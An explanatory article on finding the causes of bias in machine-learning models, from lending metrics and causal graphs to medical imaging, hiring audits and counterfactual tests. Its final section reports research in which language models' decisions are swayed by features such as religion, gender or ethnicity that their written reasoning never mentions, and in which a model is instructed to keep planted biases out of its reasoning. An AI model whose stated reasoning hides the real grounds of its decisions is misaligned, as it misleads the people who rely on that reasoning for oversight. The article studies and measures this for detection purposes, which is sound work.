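# Finding the cause of a model's bias: what outputs can show and when explanation is needed

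## What is the difference between detecting, explaining and repairing a bias?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its decision rule from past examples, not from a programmer's instructions. Developers assemble old cases, each with features, such as a loan applicant's income and postcode, and a label, the answer the model must learn to predict, such as whether the applicant repaid. A training procedure searches for a rule that predicts the labels from the features. Banks use such models to score borrowers, employers to screen candidates, and American courts to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again.

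A disparity is a measured difference between groups of people in a model's outputs or errors, whatever its cause. A bias is a disparity, or a dependence on a group attribute such as race or sex, that somebody judges to be a fault. Detecting a bias means measuring the disparity and making that judgement. Explaining it means finding out what produces the disparity. Repairing it means changing something so that the fault goes away and stays away once the model is in use, which takes more than improving its test score.

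### One gap, four possible causes

Suppose a bank's model approves loans for 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 250 of 1,000 from group B. The selection rates are 40% and 25%, and the selection-rate ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher, 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625. Under the four-fifths rule, a traditional rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly audit that reports selection rates and ratios of this kind (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024).

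Chance can produce such a ratio. If the model had approved 8 of 20 applicants from A and 5 of 20 from B, the ratio would also be 0.625, but the groups would be too small to conclude much from it. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the gap of 15 percentage points is about seven times its standard error (the typical size of its random variation), so we can rule out chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, objects to comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold because this raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones.

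The arithmetic does not show whether the gap is a fault. In April 2026 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no liability for unequal effects alone, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The Bureau contrasted that act with the Fair Housing Act, which does allow tests of effects, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule*. So a ratio of 0.625 may count against a lender under the Fair Housing Act but not under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

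To work out what could have produced the 400 and the 250, we first assume that the groups are equally good borrowers and that 500 people in each would repay.

The bank may have trained its model on the verdicts of former loan officers who turned away good borrowers from group B out of prejudice. A model that predicts those verdicts well will turn them away too. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, define label bias as a mismatch between the recorded label and the thing one wants to predict, where the mismatch is more frequent in one group than in another. On that definition nobody can find label bias by staring at the data alone, since somebody first has to say what the label was supposed to capture. Nor does it take a prejudiced official. Developers often use arrests as a stand-in for crime, and *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019)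 notes that heavier policing of minority communities changes how the one maps onto the other. The response to biased labels is better labels: actual repayment in place of officers' opinions, say, or a fresh review of old files. (Repayment has its own hole. The bank never learns what the people it refused would have done.)

Alternatively, the training file may hold 20,000 people from A and 300 from B. The model learns the signs of a good borrower in A, perhaps many years with one employer, but has too few cases from B to learn that steady rent payments are the better sign there. Good borrowers from B then get middling scores and fall below the cutoff. To repair this, the bank should gather more cases from B or fit a separate rule for it. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) mentions a possible real case, in which commercial image programs had trouble classifying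 the gender of dark-skinned people, potentially because popular collections of face images contained few of them.

If members of B live mostly in districts where many borrowers have defaulted, a model that uses postcode may score a reliable earner from B by her district's record. Postcode is then a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute such as race. American lenders once did this deliberately, which is called redlining, and *Evaluating Fairness Metrics in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2018) warns that naive use of machine learning can have the same effect unintentionally. Deleting the group attribute from the data does not help much, because a model can reconstruct it from other features, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call redundant encodings in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. The bank could drop the postcode, or add facts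 about the individual, such as income and credit history, so that the district carries less weight.

Finally, the groups may not be equally able to repay. If 500 people in A would repay but only 250 in B, perhaps because B's members earn less, an accurate model will approve fewer people in B. The model then needs no repair. The bank might still offer smaller loans or guarantees, or, as Corbett-Davies and Goel accept, set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, but that would be a policy decision. Whether a disparity is legal can depend on the same distinction. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer's demand for a high-school diploma, which kept most Black employees from promotion, because the diploma had little to do with the job. If the diploma had been necessary for the job, the same disparity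 would have been legal.

The responses are not interchangeable, so a bank cannot simply apply all of them and ignore the cause. Li and colleagues took US census data on income, constructed a "true" label in which women did as well as men, and trained a model on the original labels, which were less favourable to women. A procedure designed to improve fairness then chose up to 200 more people to add to the training data. As they were added, the accuracy gap between the sexes shrank when measured against the original labels but grew when measured against the "true" ones.

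In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues compared the effects of different data flaws by damaging the training data of seven public datasets in controlled ways and testing the resulting models on undamaged data. In the census dataset, the task is to identify people who earn more than $50,000. The model trained on undamaged data correctly identified a larger share of high-earning men than of high-earning women, with a gap of 0.08. Removing every woman from the training data raised the gap to 0.21, as did keeping the women but relabelling a fifth of the high earners among them as low earners. On most of the other datasets, removing the disadvantaged group altogether changed little. This is surprising, given how often people blame bias on a lack of data, but the experiments used deliberate damage to a few standard datasets, so the result may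 not carry over to every kind of system.

### Measures that use the true outcomes

The selection-rate ratio doesn't account for who would have repaid, but the true and false positive rates do. The true positive rate is the share of applicants who would repay that the model approves, and the false positive rate is the share of those who would not repay that it approves. The table shows both rates for the bank in two cases, one where 500 people in group B would repay and one where 250 would. Approvals are 400 and 250 in both cases.

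| | Group A (500 would repay) | Group B, if 500 would repay | Group B, if 250 would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 350 | 200 | 175 |
| Approved, would default | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| True positive rate | 350/500 = 0.70 | 200/500 = 0.40 | 175/250 = 0.70 |
| False positive rate | 50/500 = 0.10 | 50/500 = 0.10 | 75/750 = 0.10 |
| Share of approved who repay | 350/400 = 87.5% | 200/250 = 80% | 175/250 = 70% |

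Hardt and colleagues say that a model satisfies equalized odds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are each the same across groups, and equal opportunity when the true positive rates are the same. If 500 people in B would repay, the bank's model fails both tests, because a good borrower has a 70% chance of a loan in A and a 40% chance in B. If only 250 would repay, it passes both, though the selection-rate ratio is still 0.625. The true outcomes therefore separate two cases that the ratio can't, provided the bank's records of them are accurate. If the records wrongly listed half of B's good borrowers as bad, the first case could look just like the second.

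Lenders' models commonly estimate each applicant's probability of repayment and approve everyone above a cut-off. These scores are calibrated within groups if a given score means the same thing in each group. Of 200 applicants from group A with a score of 0.8, about 160 should repay, and of 50 applicants from group B with that score, about 40 should. If only 30 of the 50 do, the score overstates how likely those applicants were to repay. Calibration is a weak guarantee of fairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that a bank could redline by scoring people on neighbourhood alone and ignoring their income, and its scores would still be calibrated as long as both groups default at similar rates within each neighbourhood.

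Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score generally cannot satisfy all these measures at once. They required calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people who would repay, and equal average scores across groups among people who would default. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have the same base rate, meaning the same share of people who would repay.

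For simple approve-or-refuse decisions the conflict comes down to an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017 and that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses. Write *p* for the base rate, TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates, and PPV for the share of approved applicants who repay:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{TPR}$$

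For group A this gives 1 × (0.125/0.875) × 0.70 = 0.10, as in the table. Group B has 250 good borrowers, so *p*/(1−*p*) is one third. If the bank wants approvals in B to be as reliable as those in A, at 87.5%, while keeping the true positive rate at 0.70, the false positive rate in B has to fall to about 0.03. The two groups then have different false positive rates, which violates equalized odds. Someone has to choose between equal error rates and equally reliable approvals, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* bases the choice on how the model is used. Equal false positive rates matter most where a false positive means locking up a person who would not have offended, and calibration matters most where a doctor reads the score and applies a single cut-off.

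### Two senses of "why"

The question "Why does the model approve fewer people from group B?" can be about the mechanism of the disparity or its origin. The mechanism is whatever in the trained model produces the disparity, such as a heavy weight on postcode. The origin is whatever in the data, labels, training objective or society led the model to acquire that mechanism, such as biased labels or thin data. The same mechanism can have different origins. A model may rely on postcode because the old loan officers avoided certain districts, or because nobody recorded applicants' incomes and postcode was the next best predictor. In the first case, if the bank deletes the postcode, the retrained model may make the same decisions using applicants' schools or first names.

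Experiments by Ceccon and colleagues show that prejudiced labels do more harm when the remaining features let the model infer a person's group. The researchers measured how well those features reveal the group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is certainty. In the census income dataset, the score for sex was 0.93, and relabelling all the high-earning women in the training data as low earners widened the gap in true positive rates from 0.08 to 0.55. In an employment dataset where the score for ethnicity was 0.68, the same kind of relabelling widened the gap only from 0.05 to 0.09.

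The word "explanation" obscures this distinction. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, remarks that in machine learning it refers to how a model works, not how the world works. Even a flawless explanation in that sense describes only the model's mechanism.

### What an investigator gets to see

Calculating the ratio and the error rates requires only a log of decisions, outcomes and group membership. Anyone who wants more than that needs the developer's permission. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can send the model inputs and read its outputs, for instance by submitting one loan application twice with different postcodes. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's parameters (the numbers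 set by training) and its internal activity, and train the model further. Grey-box access is partial access between these two. Outside-the-box access covers material beyond the model itself, such as training data, source code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

Roughly, white-box access helps explain the mechanism of a bias and outside-the-box access helps trace its origin, and neither can replace the other. Cen and Alur point out that the same training data can yield many different models, so an auditor cannot tell from the data alone how any one of them behaves. And an auditor cannot learn the developer's reasoning from the finished model.

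An interpretable model has a decision rule that a person can read directly and in full, such as a short list of if-then conditions on income and debt. A post hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's decision that a separate method produces afterward, and it may not match what the model computes.

### Changing the number and fixing the fault

To repair a bias, developers can alter the data before training, penalise unequal results during training, or adjust the outputs afterwards. Ferrara notes that the last option needs no retraining, which makes it attractive for systems already in use. Our bank could lower the cut-off for group B until the model approves 400 people there as well. This would quickly bring the ratio to 1.0 without anyone having to find the cause of the bias.

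If 500 people in B would repay, many of the 150 new loans could go to good borrowers whom the model had wrongly refused. If only 250 would, at least 150 of the 400 approved borrowers will default, up from 75, and the loans will leave them worse off. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found a milder version of this contrast in simulations. Forcing equal approval rates reduced accuracy only slightly when past injustice had distorted one of the model's features, and considerably more when it had distorted another.

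Someone who has only a model's outputs may want to know whether they can reveal the cause of a disparity and whether they can show which change would repair it. The second may be possible even if the first is not, since a bank might try a change, wait, and see who repays.

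## Can group statistics on outputs identify the cause of a disparity?

Group statistics on outputs generally cannot identify the cause of a disparity. Hardt and colleagues proved this in the 2016 paper that introduced equalized odds. They constructed two situations in which a lender's scores produce exactly the same statistics, although in one people receive lower scores for belonging to a group and in the other scores depend only on wealth. A developer should respond to the two situations differently, but cannot tell them apart using records of scores, groups and repayments, however many there are.

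The proof covers what the paper calls oblivious tests, which use only the joint distribution of the true outcome, the group and the score, meaning how often each combination of the three occurs. An auditor can calculate selection rates, error rates and calibration from this distribution, so the proof applies to all of them.

### Two lenders with identical statistics

Let $Y$ be 1 if an applicant would repay and −1 if not. Let $A$ be the applicant's group, 1 for the advantaged group and −1 for the disadvantaged one, with half of all applicants in each. ($A$ is now a variable, not the name of a group.)

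In Scenario I, the groups repay at different rates for reasons that the lender does not record:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid A=a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2a}}$$

This comes to 88% in the advantaged group and 12% in the disadvantaged group. The lender sees each applicant's financial record, $X_2$, which equals $Y$ plus random noise from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In both groups, good borrowers therefore have an average record of 1 and bad borrowers an average of −1. The lender also sees $X_1$, a feature that reveals the group, such as the languages spoken at home. In this example, $X_1$ equals $A$. The most accurate score is $R^* = X_1 + X_2 = A + X_2$, so two people with identical records get scores two points apart if they belong to different groups.

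In Scenario II, the lender sees wealth, $X_3$, and group membership affects repayment only through wealth:

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid X_3=x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

Wealth within each group follows a mixture of two bell curves, again with standard deviation 1. In the advantaged group, 88% of people belong to a curve centred on 2 and 12% to one centred on 0. In the disadvantaged group, 88% belong to a curve centred on −2 and 12% to one centred on 0. The most accurate score is wealth itself, $R^* = X_3$.

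The spread of scores is the same in both scenarios. In Scenario I, a good borrower in group $a$ scores $a + 1$ plus noise, and a bad borrower scores $a - 1$ plus noise. Good borrowers make up 88% of the advantaged group and 12% of the disadvantaged group, so the scores have exactly the same mixture distribution as wealth in Scenario II.

That leaves the chance of repayment at a given score $r$. By Bayes' rule, the odds of repayment in Scenario I are the odds for the applicant's group, $e^{2a}$, multiplied by how much likelier that score is for a good borrower than for a bad one, $e^{2(r-a)}$:

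$$e^{2a} \times e^{2(r-a)} = e^{2r}$$

The group cancels out, so an applicant with score $r$ repays with probability $1/(1+e^{-2r})$, as in Scenario II. The two scenarios also have the same group sizes and the same distribution of scores within each group, so the joint distribution of group, score and repayment is the same.

Now suppose the lender approves everyone who scores above zero. The results in both scenarios are as follows, per 1,000 applicants in each group.

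| | Advantaged group | Disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 881 | 119 |
| Approved, would repay | 861 | 60 |
| Approved, would default | 60 | 20 |
| True positive rate | 97.7% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2.3% |
| Correct decisions | 92% | 92% |

A good borrower in the advantaged group is almost certain to get a loan, while one in the disadvantaged group has an even chance. Any auditor who looked at error rates would investigate this, but one who compared only overall accuracy would miss it.

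In Scenario I, the developer should stop using the languages spoken at home and score people on their financial records alone. Both groups then have a true positive rate of 84% and a false positive rate of 16%. Overall accuracy falls from 92% to 84%, which is worse for the lender, but people with the same financial record now get the same score.

In Scenario II, the lender has no stand-in for group membership to remove. To reach the same error rates, it would have to subtract $A$ from each person's wealth, which adds a point for members of the disadvantaged group and takes one from everybody else. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of "corrective discrimination". Subtracting $A$ from the score ends unequal treatment of people with the same record in Scenario I, but it introduces unequal treatment of people with the same wealth in Scenario II. The statistics for the two scenarios are identical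 after the correction, as they were before it. A developer in Scenario II might do better to look for features that measure the ability to repay more directly than wealth does, and Hardt and colleagues recommend better features and more data before adjusting thresholds.

Seeing the features isn't enough for the auditor to identify the cause. A single dataset can contain all three, with $X_3 = X_1 + X_2$. If the columns have no labels, the auditor can see that one is the sum of the other two but can't tell which are real quantities. $X_3$ might be wealth, which drives repayment, and $X_2$ only what remains after somebody subtracted the group, $X_1$. Or $X_2$ might be a financial record and $X_3$ only a total. A label such as "annual income" would help a great deal, but it is knowledge about the world that nobody can compute from the columns.

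### Medical scans and opposite repairs

Hardt and colleagues chose their distributions to make the match exact. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, argue that a similar problem arises in medical imaging, where developers train models to detect disease in scans. They call a dataset unbiased if, once we know the visible signs of disease in a scan, signs of the patient's group add nothing to the prediction of the label. They describe three ways a dataset can fail this condition, each with a pair of hypothetical examples. The model should use the group information in one example of each pair and ignore it in the other, but we cannot tell the two apart from observational data alone.

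A prevalence disparity means that the disease is more common in one group within the dataset. Suppose a model predicts biopsy results from photographs of skin lesions, and patients of some races have poorer access to dermatology clinics. The disease rates for each race in the clinics' records are then inaccurate, and a model trained on those records would over-diagnose or under-diagnose some patients elsewhere. Adversarial training is one possible repair. A second model learns to predict the patient's race from the first model's internal representation of the image, and the training procedure penalises the first model whenever the prediction is correct, which pushes the first model to discard information about race.

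The same repair would force a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from brain scans to ignore signs of age, which would make its predictions worse. Alzheimer's is also more common in one age group, but the difference is real and will still be there when doctors use the model. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers may even need to supply the patient's age separately if the model can't infer it from the scan.

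In a presentation disparity, the same disease looks different in different groups. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors elsewhere, the disease will look more advanced in that region's scans, and a model may learn to rely on quirks of the local scanners. Jones and colleagues know of no general fix for this except better data. Breast cancer also looks different in men and women because their breast density differs, but a model should learn that difference.

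An annotation disparity means that similar patients get different labels. Developers sometimes label chest X-rays by using a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' written reports. If the language model is less accurate in Spanish than in English, patients in Spanish-speaking hospitals will more often get wrong labels. Collecting more scans from those hospitals would only add more wrong labels. The test labels have the same flaw, so the measured error rates are unreliable too, and the developer may have to relabel the scans consistently.

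Jones and colleagues suggest deciding whether a model should use a group difference by imagining an unbiased setting in which doctors would use the model and asking whether the difference would still exist there. This is a rough guide, and applying it takes medical and ethical judgement.

Ceccon and colleagues found, with census and employment data, that wrong labels do more harm when a model can infer the group. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, found the same pattern in medical images. For each of eleven combinations of an image dataset and a patient attribute, such as sex, they relabelled a quarter of the sick people in one group as healthy, trained models on the altered data, and tested them on correct labels. They also scored how easily a model could read the group from the image, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (certainty). Sex was hard to read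 from photographs of the retina (0.64) and very easy from chest X-rays (0.99). The wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy when the score was below 0.9, but above that, accuracy for the mislabelled group fell further as the score rose.

This is probably because a model that cannot tell the groups apart must apply the same rule to everyone, so the mislabelled group benefits from the other group's correct labels. Equal error rates are therefore poor evidence that the labels are correct.

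Jones and Glocker also trained models to discard group information, under each of the three kinds of disparity, and tested them on unbiased data. When the group was easy to read from the image, this improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group and left it about the same for the other. Accuracy got substantially worse for both groups when the group was hard to read. The results also varied widely between the kinds of disparity, which they treat as initial evidence that the right repair depends on the cause. They also proved that if a model is used on patients from the same distribution as its training data, a method that removes group information which ordinary training would have used must also discard information useful for prediction.

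### When pooled figures hide the disparity

An auditor who pools the wrong figures may miss a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examines the hiring tools of pymetrics, a company that asks job applicants to play short online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in a role from that of random people in its database. The model then recommends applicants who play like the employees. The researchers obtained about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

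Over all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The selection-rate ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and earlier research by the company had also found no differences that would prompt legal scrutiny. But US guidelines assess discrimination job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact, the legal term for such a disparity, if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The 10.6% figure is corrected for the false alarms that so many tests would produce, and the uncorrected figure is 17.6%.

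Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. In our own numerical example, 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 600 Black and 500 White applicants for the warehouse, and 300 Black and 500 White applicants for finance. The ratio in finance is 0.6, far below the threshold. Across both kinds of job, the tool recommends 45% of Black and 50% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, the same as in the real data.

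Sorting positions into broad occupations did not help much. Bommasani and colleagues found pooled ratios above 0.8 for Black applicants in every occupational group except architecture and engineering, where the ratio was 0.65. They also point out that the official example calculation for New York City's Local Law 144 appears to merge data from different positions and employers. A company that followed the example could therefore report a clean audit even if some positions showed a disparity.

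The breakdown by position shows where the disparity is but doesn't explain it. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that they had no causal evidence. Bana guessed that behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having applicants inflate balloons, and people who grew up poor may play it differently. Bana also noted that each model learns from a firm's current employees, who may not be diverse. Pymetrics should change or remove some gameplay features if the games cause the disparity, but the client should supply different examples if the choice of employees does.

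A third possibility is that the games measure something the jobs require. Bommasani and colleagues could not check this, because they had no independent measure of how good the applicants were or how well the models predicted success at work. They also could not compare the tools' results with the decisions the same employers would have made without them, so Stanford HAI's statement that the tools "increase racial bias" goes further than the evidence. The result is more puzzling because pymetrics tries to remove such disparities before it releases a model. Outside researchers funded by the company had examined seven of its models and confirmed that training included a constraint for this purpose.

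### Breaking the tie with causal assumptions

Pooled figures can also suggest discrimination where a closer look finds none. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. Adjusted for department, women's admission rate was slightly higher than men's. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) uses this case to introduce the idea of a resolving variable, which is one that group membership influences in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Department choice is a resolving variable here if we accept that women chose freely. Someone who thinks schools steered girls away from the less competitive subjects might not accept that, and admissions figures alone would not settle the disagreement.

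Kilbertus and colleagues redraw the two lending scenarios as causal graphs, diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. A score shows unresolved discrimination if some chain of arrows leads from the group to the score without passing through a resolving variable. If we accept wealth as resolving, the score in Scenario II does not show unresolved discrimination, because the group affects it only through wealth. The score in Scenario I does, because the group also affects it through the languages spoken at home. The researchers proved that statistics alone cannot in general determine whether a score shows unresolved discrimination, even when the resolving variables are already specified, so an auditor also needs the causal graph.

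One objection to the proof is that its two scenarios match only by coincidence. Statisticians can often recover part of a causal graph from data if they assume faithfulness, meaning that variables are unrelated only when the graph's arrows imply it, never because two influences happen to cancel. Under that assumption and a more standard one, the two scenarios would produce different patterns in the data. The distributions that Hardt and colleagues chose violate faithfulness, and slightly different wealth distributions would break the exact match.

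Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellations arise naturally when people design predictors. In Scenario I, for example, the best score already accounts for everything that group membership reveals about repayment, so at any given score the two groups repay equally often, as they would if wealth explained everything. Ordinary training for accuracy is meant to produce such a score. The exact tie is artificial, but an auditor shouldn't count on cancellations being rare.

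Causal assumptions also affect the size of a correction. Suppose a bank wants its scores not to depend on neighbourhood, but uses income, which neighbourhood affects. Kilbertus and colleagues would subtract from each person's income the part that neighbourhood causes. Suppose also that one unit of neighbourhood quality raises income by one unit, and that belonging to the advantaged group raises both neighbourhood quality and income. A simple regression of income on neighbourhood quality would attribute some of the group's effect to neighbourhood. If all the effects and the random variation in neighbourhood quality are of size one, the regression gives 1.5 instead of the true value of 1, and the bank would subtract 50% too much. To avoid this, the bank has to know that the group affects both variables.

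Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that statistics can still help identify the cause of a disparity. Even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose circumstances differ, so a performance gap is weak evidence of a fault. They therefore reweight the whole population until its features match those of one group, then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on that group. If the gap disappears, the group's different mix of cases accounts for it. If it persists, people with the same recorded features may have different outcomes in different groups, and the developer should look for a missing feature.

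A test of this method on US census data used race and ethnicity as the groups. For a model that predicts whether someone has a high income, differences in the mix of cases between groups explained much of the gap in performance. For a model that predicts enrolment in public health insurance, they generally did not, and adding race and ethnicity as an input improved the predictions for nearly every group. The method gives developers useful guidance and requires only features, outcomes and predictions.

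However, the method can't distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by a badly fitted model. It also depends on who is in the data. For example, a bank's repayment records leave out everyone the bank refused. If the chance of appearing in the data depends on the outcome and on either the group or the features, a score that looks accurate for every group in the records can be wrong for some groups in the full population. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that such cases require explicit assumptions about how people came to be in the data.

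Even a correct causal graph is not enough to answer some questions. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) calls a quantity identifiable if every causal model with the same graph and data gives it the same value. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) contains two models that share a graph and data but differ on counterfactual fairness, meaning whether a particular person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. Nobody observes both decisions for the same person, so an auditor who wants an answer about an individual has to assume the full equations behind the graph.

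### What the proof leaves open

The theorem of Hardt and colleagues shows that no test can distinguish a particular pair of cases using only the joint distribution of outcome, group and score, even with a larger sample or a better statistic. Some other causes can be distinguished. With accurate repayment records, a bank can tell a model that refuses good borrowers from one that receives fewer applications from them, as in the previous section's worked example.

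The theorem also does not apply to experiments. If an auditor could submit the same application twice and change only the languages spoken at home, the score would change by two points in Scenario I and not change in Scenario II. Someone who could study how the lender built the model might not need the experiment, since a list of the features and their meanings would be enough to distinguish the scenarios.

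The medical examples are harder. Suppose one model infers race from a photograph of a skin lesion and another infers age from a brain scan. If an experimenter altered the signs of race or age in the images, both models' outputs would change. This would show that both models use group information to predict disease. Whether they should do so depends on how the patients came to be in the dataset, and finding that out requires asking the clinics which patients they see and which they turn away.

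## What can be learned by changing the inputs to a closed system?

Long before anyone tried it on software, economists tested human employers by changing one feature of an application and keeping the rest the same. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés, giving each one either a very White-sounding or a very Black-sounding name. Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black-sounding names got about one for every 15.

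In an employer's ordinary records, race is correlated with schooling, neighbourhood and work history, any of which could explain a gap in callbacks. Here the researchers assigned the names at random, so they were unrelated to the quality of the résumés, and the gap therefore came from the names. The reason employers reacted to the names is less clear. NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a digest from the research organisation that issued the paper, offers two explanations: the employers were prejudiced, or they took race as a sign of lower productivity.

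Models are easier to test than employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would probably notice, but an auditor can send both versions to a model in separate requests, repeat this thousands of times, and compare each pair of answers.

### Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Somebody still has to decide which feature to alter. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice for language models, the programs behind chatbots, in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. They looked for features that change a model's decisions but are missing from the reasons it gives. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to catch bad decisions by reading it.

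The procedure sorts a set of cases, such as loan applications, into ten groups by similarity, takes three from each, and asks a language model which features might sway a decision. This model is given the applications but not the decisions of the model under test, so it cannot tailor its suggestions to the results. For each feature, a language model then writes two versions of an application, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes it. Another check looks for pairs that differ in any other way, and it eliminated 42% of the candidate features.

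The model under test now decides both versions of each application. Suppose that in 2,500 pairs it approves only the version with the feature 220 times and only the version without it 130 times. The approval rates differ by 90/2,500, or 3.6 percentage points. If the feature made no difference, the 350 split decisions should fall about evenly, 175 each way. McNemar's test measures how far they depart from that:

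$$\chi^2 = \frac{(220-130)^2}{220+130} \approx 23$$

A split this uneven would occur by chance less than twice in a million tries. One pair with opposite decisions proves little, since a language model may give different answers to the same question. If the researchers tested enough features, some would pass by luck, so they divide the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of features tested.

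Finally, another language model reads the reasoning behind the split decisions. If the model under test gave the feature as a reason in more than 30% of them, the procedure discards the feature, because anyone reading the reasoning could have spotted it. An earlier step applies the same cut-off to the unaltered cases. Religion was one of the features that passed both checks. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application identified the applicant as belonging to a minority religion. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by creditworthiness for the other, and did not mention religion in either answer.

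Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The table lists the features that changed decisions without appearing in the reasoning. It gives the range where the researchers tested several versions of a feature.

| Task | Favoured feature | Models | Gain in acceptance rate (percentage points) |
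|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Female | Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black-sounding name or similar cue | Gemma 3 12B, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Speaks Spanish | QwQ-32B | 4.0 |
| Loans | Female | Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Proficient English | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.1–4.8 |
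| Loans | Formal tone | Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 3.3–4.4 |
| Loans | Ethnic minority | QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Minority religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.7 |
| Admissions | Female | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minority | Gemma 3 12B and 27B, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

A model that is missing from a row can still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast appears rarely, partly because the procedure discards features that a model discusses openly, and Grok often discusses demographics. One race-related feature came up in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's.

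To check the method, the researchers wrote biases into one model's instructions and, in half the cases, told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning. The procedure found 34 of the 40 hidden biases, always in the right direction, and correctly discarded all 40 that the model had not been told to hide. This is good evidence that the procedure can find the kinds of bias it tests for. The sizes of the natural biases are less certain, because the 95% confidence interval includes zero for about a third of them.

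Further experiments can narrow down what a model is responding to. The job advertisement in the hiring task didn't ask for Spanish, and a follow-up test suggested that QwQ-32B was responding to ethnicity or culture as well as to the ability to speak another language. But Arcuschin and colleagues accept that a black-box method can't identify the precise causal pathway.

### How the test affects the result

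Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less. They gave five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications and descriptions of emergency patients, changing only the names. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black and White applicants' chances of making the shortlist differed by 0.2 percentage points, with a margin of error small enough to rule out a gap of three to five points. The two studies can both be right, since they used different models and prompts, and Vohra and Ravikiran switched off the models' reasoning where they could, but reading only one would give the wrong idea of how general its result is.

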